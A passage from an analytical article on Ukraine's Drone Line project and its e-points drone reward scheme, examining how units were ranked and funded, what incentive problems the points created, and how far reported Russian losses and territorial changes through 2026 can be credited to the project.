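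The list of rewarded tasks has also grown. By November 2025 units could earn points for reconnaissance, artillery hits and deliveries by unmanned vehicles, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine added snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down drones, along with a multiplier for innovative uses of unmanned systems, according to its *Updated e-Points system*.

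### How the ranking picked the first units

The scheme gave the army its first comparable record of what each drone unit was hitting. Someone responsible for the scheme told Ukrainska Pravda that there were "plenty of surprises". The best known was Phoenix, a Border Guard unit that had attracted little notice but was consistently near the top by number of strikes. When the Drone Line's organisers needed candidates, they could consult the ranking. A source in the project said commanders who had started with a few crews could now rise by being effective, without connections to a group of generals.

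The Drone Line's founders were five strong units that were willing to join, but not the top five. Fedorov later called them the five most effective units under the scheme, according to Censor.NET's *More than 1,000 Drone Line crews are hitting every fourth target*, but some of the commanders whom the organisers approached had refused. Around the time of the launch, the journalist Yurii Butusov listed the country's best drone units in *Destruction rating*. He named Magyar's Birds, which was a founder, and the National Guard's Lazar detachment and the Security Service's Alpha centre, which were not. In May 2026 Alpha led the ranking with 101,074 points, ahead of Magyar's Birds with 66,718.

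The ranking also had a serious failure in December 2024, just before the launch, when one brigade reported more destroyed targets than any of the three units on Butusov's list. Neighbouring units did not believe it. Butusov found that the brigade had performed very well but had counted some soldiers several times. It had also claimed two four-man assault groups whose deaths the video did not show, and an undamaged armoured vehicle.

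Nobody in Kyiv caught the errors. The "OP", presumably the President's Office, had taken over the distribution of drones from Fedorov that month, and it was unclear whom the checkers answered to. They later deducted 300 points, which moved the brigade to "a slightly different place", and let neighbouring units check each other's claims. Butusov says he originally proposed such a ranking, so he has an interest in its reputation. Still, his account suggests that the errors distorted the ranking but did not make it useless.

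### State and Dutch money

Membership brought money, more ammunition and staff, and faster access to recruits. Oleksiuk, the commander of Phoenix, told Ukrainska Pravda that basic training took 30 days for the project's soldiers and 45 for everyone else. Training centres and pilot schools also gave the project's soldiers priority. The shorter course fills crews sooner, but recruits arrive with 15 days less training.

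The amount of money is much harder to establish:

| When | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget | $117 million | State allocation to the Drone Line |
| March 2025 | €700 million | Dutch money for drones |
| 30 March 2025 | €500 million | Dutch money for the Drone Line |
| Spring 2025 | UAH 22 billion ($529 million) | The five founding units, from Oleksiuk's figures |
| August 2025 | UAH 8 billion | Drone Line units and newly formed drone units |
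| Spring 2026 | $880 million | The Drone Line's total package |
| April 2026 | €248 million | Dutch money for drones |
| June 2026 | €250 million | Further Dutch money for drones |

Oleksiuk recalled that each regiment had received UAH 4 billion from the state budget and Magyar's Birds UAH 6 billion, but added "if I'm not mistaken". His total is more than four times the state allocation that Khomenko reported in *Netherlands to Provide €500 Million for Drone Production and Deployment in Ukraine*. The UAH 8 billion that Glavnoe reported in August does not explain the difference, since it came after he spoke and also went to units outside the founding five. His total is close to the Dutch pledge of €500 million, then worth about $540 million. He may have been counting Dutch money that reached the units through the state budget, but the only evidence for this is that the two amounts are similar.

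The Dutch figures are easier to reconcile. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans announced the €500 million for the "drone line", as Ukrinform's *Netherlands pledges EUR 500M to Ukraine for Drone Line project* (2025) reported. Khomenko describes the €700 million as a separate, earlier pledge for drone production. At the time, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Netherlands to allocate EUR 700 million for drones* also described it as money for drones in general and mentioned the Drone Line separately.

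In June 2026, however, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Netherlands to allocate €500 million for drones for Ukraine* stated that the Dutch had given the Drone Line €700 million in 2025. The €500 million was probably part of that sum, since both pledges in full would have given the project €1.2 billion.

Fedorov attributed the whole $880 million to the Netherlands, but his ministry wrote only that the package had Dutch support. The Dutch pledged €700 million, worth about $756 million at the time. Adding Ukraine's own $117 million gives $873 million, so the $880 million may combine the two countries' money.

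In April 2026, the Dutch defence ministry announced €248 million for drones made in the Netherlands and Ukraine and said its contribution to the Drone Line had already given soldiers hundreds of thousands of drones, according to Kostina and Oliynyk, in *Netherlands allocates nearly €250m for drones for Ukraine*. The €500 million in the June headline is a new pledge, and half of it buys American weapons, including missiles to shoot down Russian ballistic missiles. The other half is for drones and is almost the same size as the April pledge, but the Ukrainian ministry calls it additional.

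### Strong units get stronger

Both the points scheme and the Drone Line reward units that already do well. Under the points scheme, a unit needs drones to earn the points it needs to get more drones. Denys compared the scheme to football's Premier League, where a team without the starting equipment can never catch up. The Drone Line gives extra money, staff and training places to units at the top of the same ranking.

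In the project's first three months, the Magyar's Birds brigade assembled more new crews than some older units had in three years of war, and it led the ranking by a wide margin. A member of the Drone Line team told Ukrainska Pravda that the team was looking for ways to keep other units competing. The gap was still large in May 2026, when Magyar's Birds earned nearly 30 times the average of about 2,300 points per unit, assuming 400 units. Much of this gap reflects size, since a brigade should earn far more than a company.

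When a drone battalion leaves its brigade, the brigade loses the pilots and the points they would have earned, which makes the pilots harder to replace. The 54th Brigade's infantry, for example, struggled after K-2 left. Ukrainska Pravda described the 54th as suffering "the most", which suggests that the former brigades of Achilles and Rarog also suffered to some degree. A brigade that gives up its drone unit benefits from the project only if that unit, or a similar one, then covers its part of the front.

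The strongest units waste fewer drones, which is still a good argument for backing them. Some of these units would have grown anyway. An FPV pilot in one of them said his company had expanded from four assault groups to 13 and had always been able to find recruits.

Units also get only a fairly small share of their drones with points. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence signed drone contracts worth more than UAH 333 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*. In June, the biggest month so far, units ordered just over UAH 5 billion of equipment with points, so six months of orders would come to at most about a tenth of the contract total. Shevko similarly found that many units got only 20% of their drones through the scheme. Most of the inequality between brigades must have other causes, such as uneven state deliveries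 and donations.

### Complaints about the points

Soldiers who spoke to the BBC had mixed opinions of the points system. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said his comrades were worn out and that little besides the points motivated them. Another, Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits and attacked vehicles that were already disabled. A second strike can make sense if the enemy might recover and repair the vehicle, but units earn points for it either way.

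The need for video also works against the Drone Line's aim of destroying Russian forces 10 to 15 kilometres behind their front. Rostyslav, from the 411th Regiment, which later joined the units the project supports, said his crews flew at that depth but often could not confirm a hit. "Those missions don't count," he said. Crews therefore have a reason to stay close to the contact line, where a second drone can film the result. This supports O'Leary's criticism, reported by Gusiev, that points gave units the wrong incentive.

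The Defence Ministry planned to adjust points for the range of a hit in 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. The change would help only if crews could also prove distant hits. The ministry's description of that year's changes mentions the innovation multiplier but no adjustment for range.

Other complaints were about which targets earned the most points. Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer, told Shevko that the scheme rewarded killing "cannon fodder" and gave crews no reason to hunt for air-defence systems. He also said that crews earned only 3.2 points for a skilled enemy drone operator. By August 2025 DroneXL reported a value of 25, so either officials had raised it sharply or Karpyuk was using a different scale.

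For the scheme's first year, reconnaissance crews earned nothing for finding a target. dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard* collected replies to a post in which Fedorov praised the scheme. One user, who described himself as a soldier, wrote that everyone flew at a target as soon as reconnaissance found it, and that friendly drones sometimes collided and exploded. Others said units had become less willing to share information. Social media comments are weak evidence, but Shevko also reported that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours and moved drones away from quiet sectors. Officials did at least fix the reconnaissance problem within months, by awarding points for finding targets.

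Fedorenko, the commander of Achilles, blamed selfish commanders and said they were a minority. He described a joint operation with the National Guard's Bureviy Brigade in which each commander insisted that the other take credit for a disputed vehicle. Fedorenko leads one of the units that gain most from the ranking, and his one example doesn't show how common such generosity is. Commanders choose whether to cooperate, but under the scheme they lose out when they give a target away. Butusov suggested ranking drone units that work for their own brigade separately from those that operate across several brigades' areas, so that they would compete less for the same targets.

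Dymytro also objected on moral grounds, saying the scheme came from a habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death". Fedorov defended it as a way to collect good data, motivate soldiers and use limited resources well. He told the BBC that changing the values visibly changed what motivated units. This influence is the main argument for the scheme, but it also makes officials responsible for what the values encourage.

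The high reward for prisoners encourages crews to spare lives. But NDTV's figures suggest that crews also have an incentive to strike wounded soldiers again, because a killed soldier earns four points more than a wounded one. The laws of war protect wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. Petrov reports 12 points for any casualty, which would remove the incentive to strike again.

### The Baseline scheme

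A software developer whom Shevko quoted asked what would happen if a quiet sector suddenly became dangerous, since its units would have earned few points the month before. "War logistics can't be run like a casino," he said. A year later the ministry partly addressed this problem by guaranteeing a monthly minimum of drones, called the Baseline Supply Level.

The ministry first announced a guaranteed supply for brigades in March 2026, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is implementing a guaranteed monthly supply of drones*. Fedorov launched the first stage with the General Staff on 30 June. He acknowledged that uneven supply between brigades made it harder for them to plan operations, according to Glavnoe. The first stage covered FPV drones with radio or fibre-optic control, Mavics, bombers, fixed-wing reconnaissance drones and light drones for middle strikes.

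Each unit receives a set allowance and picks its models through DOT-Chain. If a model is out of stock, the unit gets a similar one. Units can plan several months ahead, and manufacturers can see demand for the next six to 12 months. The allowance depends on how intense the fighting is, so units in quiet sectors still get less, but they no longer have to score hits before receiving it. Units can still earn extra equipment with e-points.

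Fedorov lost his post two weeks after the launch, but the scheme continued. From August it also covered ground robots and heavy middle-strike drones. The heavy drones go to the corps, which pass them on to units with trained crews. This gives every corps a way to strike deep behind the Russian front, even if it has no top-ranked drone unit.

It is less clear whether brigades receive their minimum. The government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier reported that DOT-Chain Defence had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over UAH 100 billion by November 2026. But the system also handles e-points orders, and the total is not broken down by brigade. Judging the scheme would require comparing each brigade's allowance with what it received, especially for brigades that rank low on points.

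## What the reported results show

The Drone Line has two goals that outsiders can check. One of the people behind it said the minimum was to stop the Russian advance completely. At the launch, Brovdi said Ukraine should also put as many Russian soldiers out of action each month as Russia recruits. In a statement published by dev.ua, he said his brigade, Magyar's Birds, was already hitting 1,300 soldiers a month for every 4,000 targets of all kinds, and that several other units were doing about the same.

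By late 2026 the Russian advance had almost stopped, and Russian losses probably exceeded recruitment. But much else changed over the same period, and the official figures do not show how much the Drone Line contributed.

### The official claims

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said in early March 2026 that the project had more than 1,000 crews and that its units accounted for nearly one in four Russian soldiers "eliminated" at the front, rising to one in three in January and February. The ministry also said that the Unmanned Systems Forces, including Drone Line units, had put about 30,000 soldiers out of action over the winter. According to RBC-Ukraine, Fedorov said in April that the figure for March was more than 10,500.

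The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine changed two of these claims on a later page. It credited Drone Line units alone with the winter's 30,000, and it applied "one in four" to targets, which include vehicles, guns and drones as well as soldiers.

The 30,000 figure almost certainly covers the whole branch. *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) reports that Brovdi put the branch's hits on soldiers in December at about 13,000. *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (ArmyInform, 2026) gives 9,387 for January and 4,688 for the first 16 days of February. If hits continued at the same pace for the rest of February, the winter total was about 30,600.

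In practice the branch and the project overlap almost completely. The ministry's list of founding and supported units includes 11 from the branch, and Brovdi counted 12 in the whole branch in January. As a result, there is no separate total for the five founders. The branch's totals also leave out Phoenix, the Border Guard's unit. Magyar's Birds is the only founder with its own figure. It claims about a sixth of Russian losses, while the branch as a whole claims more than a third, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. By those figures, the brigade would account for nearly half of the branch's hits on soldiers.

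The "one in four" figure does not fit the 10,500 soldiers hit in March. If they were a quarter of Russian losses, the total would have been about 42,000. The official total for March was lower, since Euromaidan Press reports about 39,300 losses for June 2026 and calls that the highest month since March 2025. The General Staff's running totals imply an average of about 31,000 a month from January to May, and 10,500 is about a third of that.

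The claim does fit targets of all kinds. The branch reported hitting 168,000 targets by 5 January (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage*) and 305,700 by early May (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukraine's Drone Strategy Leaves Russia Losing More Troops Than It Can Replace*), or about 34,000 a month between those dates. All Ukrainian drone units together made more than 800,000 hits in roughly the first five and a half months of the year, or nearly 150,000 a month (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026, *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*). So the branch seems to account for about a quarter of the targets that Ukrainian drones hit and a third of the soldiers.

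The branch's later figures are higher. It recorded its 100,000th hit on a soldier on 4 June 2026, 358 days after Brovdi's grouping began work, according to Ukrinform's *Росія вже втратила 100 тисяч військових через удари Сил безпілотних систем*. It hit 2,699 soldiers in the first five days of October, 39.7% more than in September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*. It hit 751 soldiers on 5 November, a record for one day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Break Their Own Record*.

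### What two videos can prove

Ukraine's drone figures are better supported than most wartime casualty claims. Two videos can show that a drone reached a soldier and what he looked like shortly afterwards, but usually not whether he later died or recovered and returned to his unit. They also can't rule out that another crew had already claimed him, as happened when one brigade counted the same soldiers several times in December 2024.

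The rule also leaves out real casualties. Kabachynskyi writes that if a drone flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside, the strike does not count unless someone sees the bodies. Brovdi concludes that the true toll is higher than the one recorded in Delta. He may be right, but nobody has published an estimate of how many hits the checkers miss or count twice.

The General Staff publishes a separate estimate of total Russian losses from all causes. Its bulletins do not distinguish the killed from the wounded, as EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) points out. The table lists this estimate beside the drone counts from Kabachynskyi and from ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026).

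| Month | Soldiers hit by all Ukrainian drones | Of these, by the Unmanned Systems Forces | General Staff total, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 16,262 | – | – |
| August 2025 | 14,480 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 24,687 | – | – |
| December 2025 | 33,019 | About 13,000 | – |
| January 2026 | 29,572 | 9,387 | – |
| March 2026 | 33,989 | Over 10,500 | – |
| April 2026 | 33,961 | 10,581 | – |
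| June 2026 | 27,072 | – | About 39,300 |
| October 2026 | 27,829 (to 25 October) | – | Over 54,000 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 68,104 |

The two counts are hard to reconcile. The drone count lists 154,274 soldiers hit from January to May 2026, while the General Staff counted only about 157,000 casualties from all causes. That leaves almost no casualties from artillery, mines and rifles. Yet in January the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributed 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. Either the General Staff was missing many casualties, or the drone count included duplicates and light wounds. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) similarly warns that two Ukrainian figures for Russian drones shot down come from different reporting systems and are not equivalent.

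From June, the General Staff's monthly total rose, reaching more than 54,000 by October, while the drone count stayed at roughly 27,000 to 35,000. Unless the General Staff changed its counting method, most of that rise came from something other than drones.

Outside estimates support the general scale of the losses. NATO's supreme commander in Europe estimated in April 2025 that Russia had suffered more than 790,000 killed and injured, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Nov. 26, 2025* (2025). That is about a tenth below the roughly 900,000 that Ukraine's own totals imply for that date. For November 2026, Western governments estimated almost 70,000 killed and seriously wounded, slightly more than Ukraine did, according to the news-summary site h.ua's *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових* (2026). These governments may rely partly on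 Ukrainian data, which would make the agreement weaker confirmation.

### Losses against recruitment

The branch says drones alone have met Brovdi's goal since December 2025. According to Khomenko, Russia recruited 148,400 people from December to April and lost 156,735 to drones. The difference is 8,335, or less than 6% of recruitment, so a modest error in either number could erase it.

Estimates of Russian recruitment differ by much more than 6%. Syrskyi gave a figure of 22,000 for January, while Kabachynskyi cites open sources that give 30,000 to 40,000 a month. If Russia recruited 35,000 a month, the number of soldiers hit by drones did not exceed recruitment in any full month from July 2025 to September 2026.

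Comparing hits with recruits also treats every wounded soldier as lost for good, because the branch's total includes all the wounded. Some of them will return to the front, though perhaps fewer than earlier in the war. According to ArmyInform, the Ukrainian research centre Come Back Alive estimated that the dead made up 56% of Russian losses by late 2025, up from 30%. One reason is that drones make it harder to evacuate the wounded.

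The size of the Russian force suggests that losses and recruitment were roughly in balance by the end of 2025. Kabachynskyi writes that observers had expected the force to exceed 800,000 troops by then, but it was just over 700,000 and no longer growing.

By autumn 2026 the evidence was much stronger, and Russia was probably losing more soldiers, from all causes combined, than it recruited. The General Staff's loss totals for October and November exceed even the highest of these recruitment estimates. The Institute for the Study of War also reported that fewer Russians were signing contracts, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

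### Ground gained and lost

Russia kept advancing throughout the Drone Line's first year, and its gains grew in the autumn. The 2025 figures below come from Russia Matters and Goyette's *Ukraine war latest* (2025). The 2026 figures come from The New Voice of Ukraine, Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera), and Костенко's *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026).

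| Period | Net change in Russian-held territory | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025, monthly average | +438 km² | Institute for the Study of War |
| 30 September–28 October 2025 | +399 km² | Institute for the Study of War |
| 28 October–25 November 2025 | +668 km² | Institute for the Study of War |
| November 2025 | +505 km² | DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project |
| October 2026 | −27 km² | Institute for the Study of War |
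| November 2026 | Less than +20 km² | Institute for the Study of War |
| November 2026 | −88 km² | Black Bird Group, which monitors the war |
| September–November 2026, total | −257 km² | Black Bird Group |

The two results for November 2026 may differ because the groups treat infiltration differently. The Institute for the Study of War counted 232 square kilometres of Russian presence, including places that Russian troops had entered but did not control, and 214 square kilometres that Ukraine liberated or cleared. The net Russian gain of 18 square kilometres therefore seems to include ground that Russia did not hold. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, also found a net Russian loss in each of the six weeks to 30 November.

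Russia's gains in late 2025 are the clearest evidence against the project's early success. Drone hits on soldiers rose by 45% between September and November, yet Russia took ground faster. Weather was part of the reason. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) described many of the advances as opportunistic and aided by seasonal conditions. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Dec 1–5 2025* (2025) described a village that fog seems to have helped Russian soldiers enter. The gains still count against the project, because fog comes every autumn and a defence that relies on cameras has to cope with it.

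Russia's gains were still small for a country of Ukraine's size. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 9, 2025* (2025) puts them at 0.77% of Ukrainian territory in 2025 up to early December. Reuters' *Enter the kill zone* (2025) had already reported in July 2025 that the drone-filled front slowed the Russian advance. But the project's minimum objective goes beyond slowing the advance, and Ukraine did not come close to meeting it until 2026. Костенко reported that, by Black Bird Group's count, November 2026 was the fourth month that year in which Russia lost more ground than it took.

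### How much the Drone Line contributed

The project probably increased Russian losses, since strong units with more crews and drones should hit more soldiers. But these units were already hitting many soldiers before the project began. If all five founding units matched the 1,300 a month that Brovdi's unit was hitting at the launch, together they were hitting 6,500 a month. In April 2026 the whole branch, including seven additional units, hit 10,581.

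The share of soldiers among the branch's targets has hardly changed either. It was about 33% for Magyar's Birds at the launch and 30% for the branch over its first 11 months. One would expect this from a project that makes good units larger without changing how they fight.

Syrskyi said the branch's effectiveness had risen from 4% to 33% since summer 2025, apparently meaning its share of Russian losses from drones. Much of that increase reflects reorganization rather than better performance, because the Drone Line's founding units joined the branch that summer and their hits began counting toward its total.

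The timing of the rise in drone hits doesn't clearly show that the project caused it. Ukrainian drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). Subtracting the monthly figures for July to December leaves about 18,000 a month for the first half of the year. The number fell to about 15,000 a month in July and August, then more than doubled by December. A delayed effect would make sense, because new crews need training and one officer expected the full launch only at the end of the year. But the rise began in September, when officials doubled the points for killing a soldier. Russia was also sending more infantry forward on foot, which gave crews more soldiers to aim at.

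Units outside the branch also improved. In December they hit about 20,000 soldiers, more than all Ukrainian drone units had hit in July. Drones had become more plentiful everywhere. By January 2026 Ukrainian industry could produce more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council. Drone hits would still have risen a great deal without the Drone Line.

The best argument for the project is how much its units achieve with few people. In January 2026 the branch had 2.2% of Ukraine's military personnel, but six of its units ranked among the country's top 13. Brovdi puts the cost of a confirmed hit on a soldier at about $882. That figure apparently covers only the drones, and critics argue that his units have had more resources than other parts of the military, the Kyiv Independent reported. A fair comparison would need to include the cost of training,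 vehicles and support crews, and an estimate of what ordinary brigades could have done with the same money.

Supporters can also cite reports from the battlefield in 2026. The Irish Times' *Volodymyr Zelenskiy dismisses Ukraine's defence minister* (2026) describes a dramatic improvement in Ukraine's position during Fedorov's six months in office. In April a deputy head of the President's Office said Ukraine had a 1.3 to 1 advantage in strike drone use. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, gave the most direct support for the kill zone in Al Jazeera's article. He said Russian infiltration was becoming less effective because Ukrainian forces had got better at finding and killing infiltrators, although he also cited falling Russian numbers.

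Elite drone units also attacked Russian supplies far beyond the kill zone. Korshak (2026) reports in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units, ‘Ace’ Pilots Targeting Russian Fuel Trucks* that from mid-April they destroyed hundreds of fuel trucks in southern Ukraine, using about 5,000 to 8,000 pilots and maintenance staff. Units that the Drone Line supports took part in such strikes, so the project deserves some of the credit. But these strikes were a different kind of operation, and their results don't prove that the 10-to-15-kilometre zone worked.

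Ukraine's ground attacks account for much of the territory Russia lost. Ukrainian troops liberated 875 square kilometres in a ten-month operation named "Whale", according to h.ua. Another operation, "Vivaldi", eliminated a Russian salient near Lyman. In the last week of November, the territory Russia lost in the Donbas was again around Kupiansk and Lyman. Russia was still gaining a little ground near Dobropillia and Druzhkivka, where it was making its main effort.
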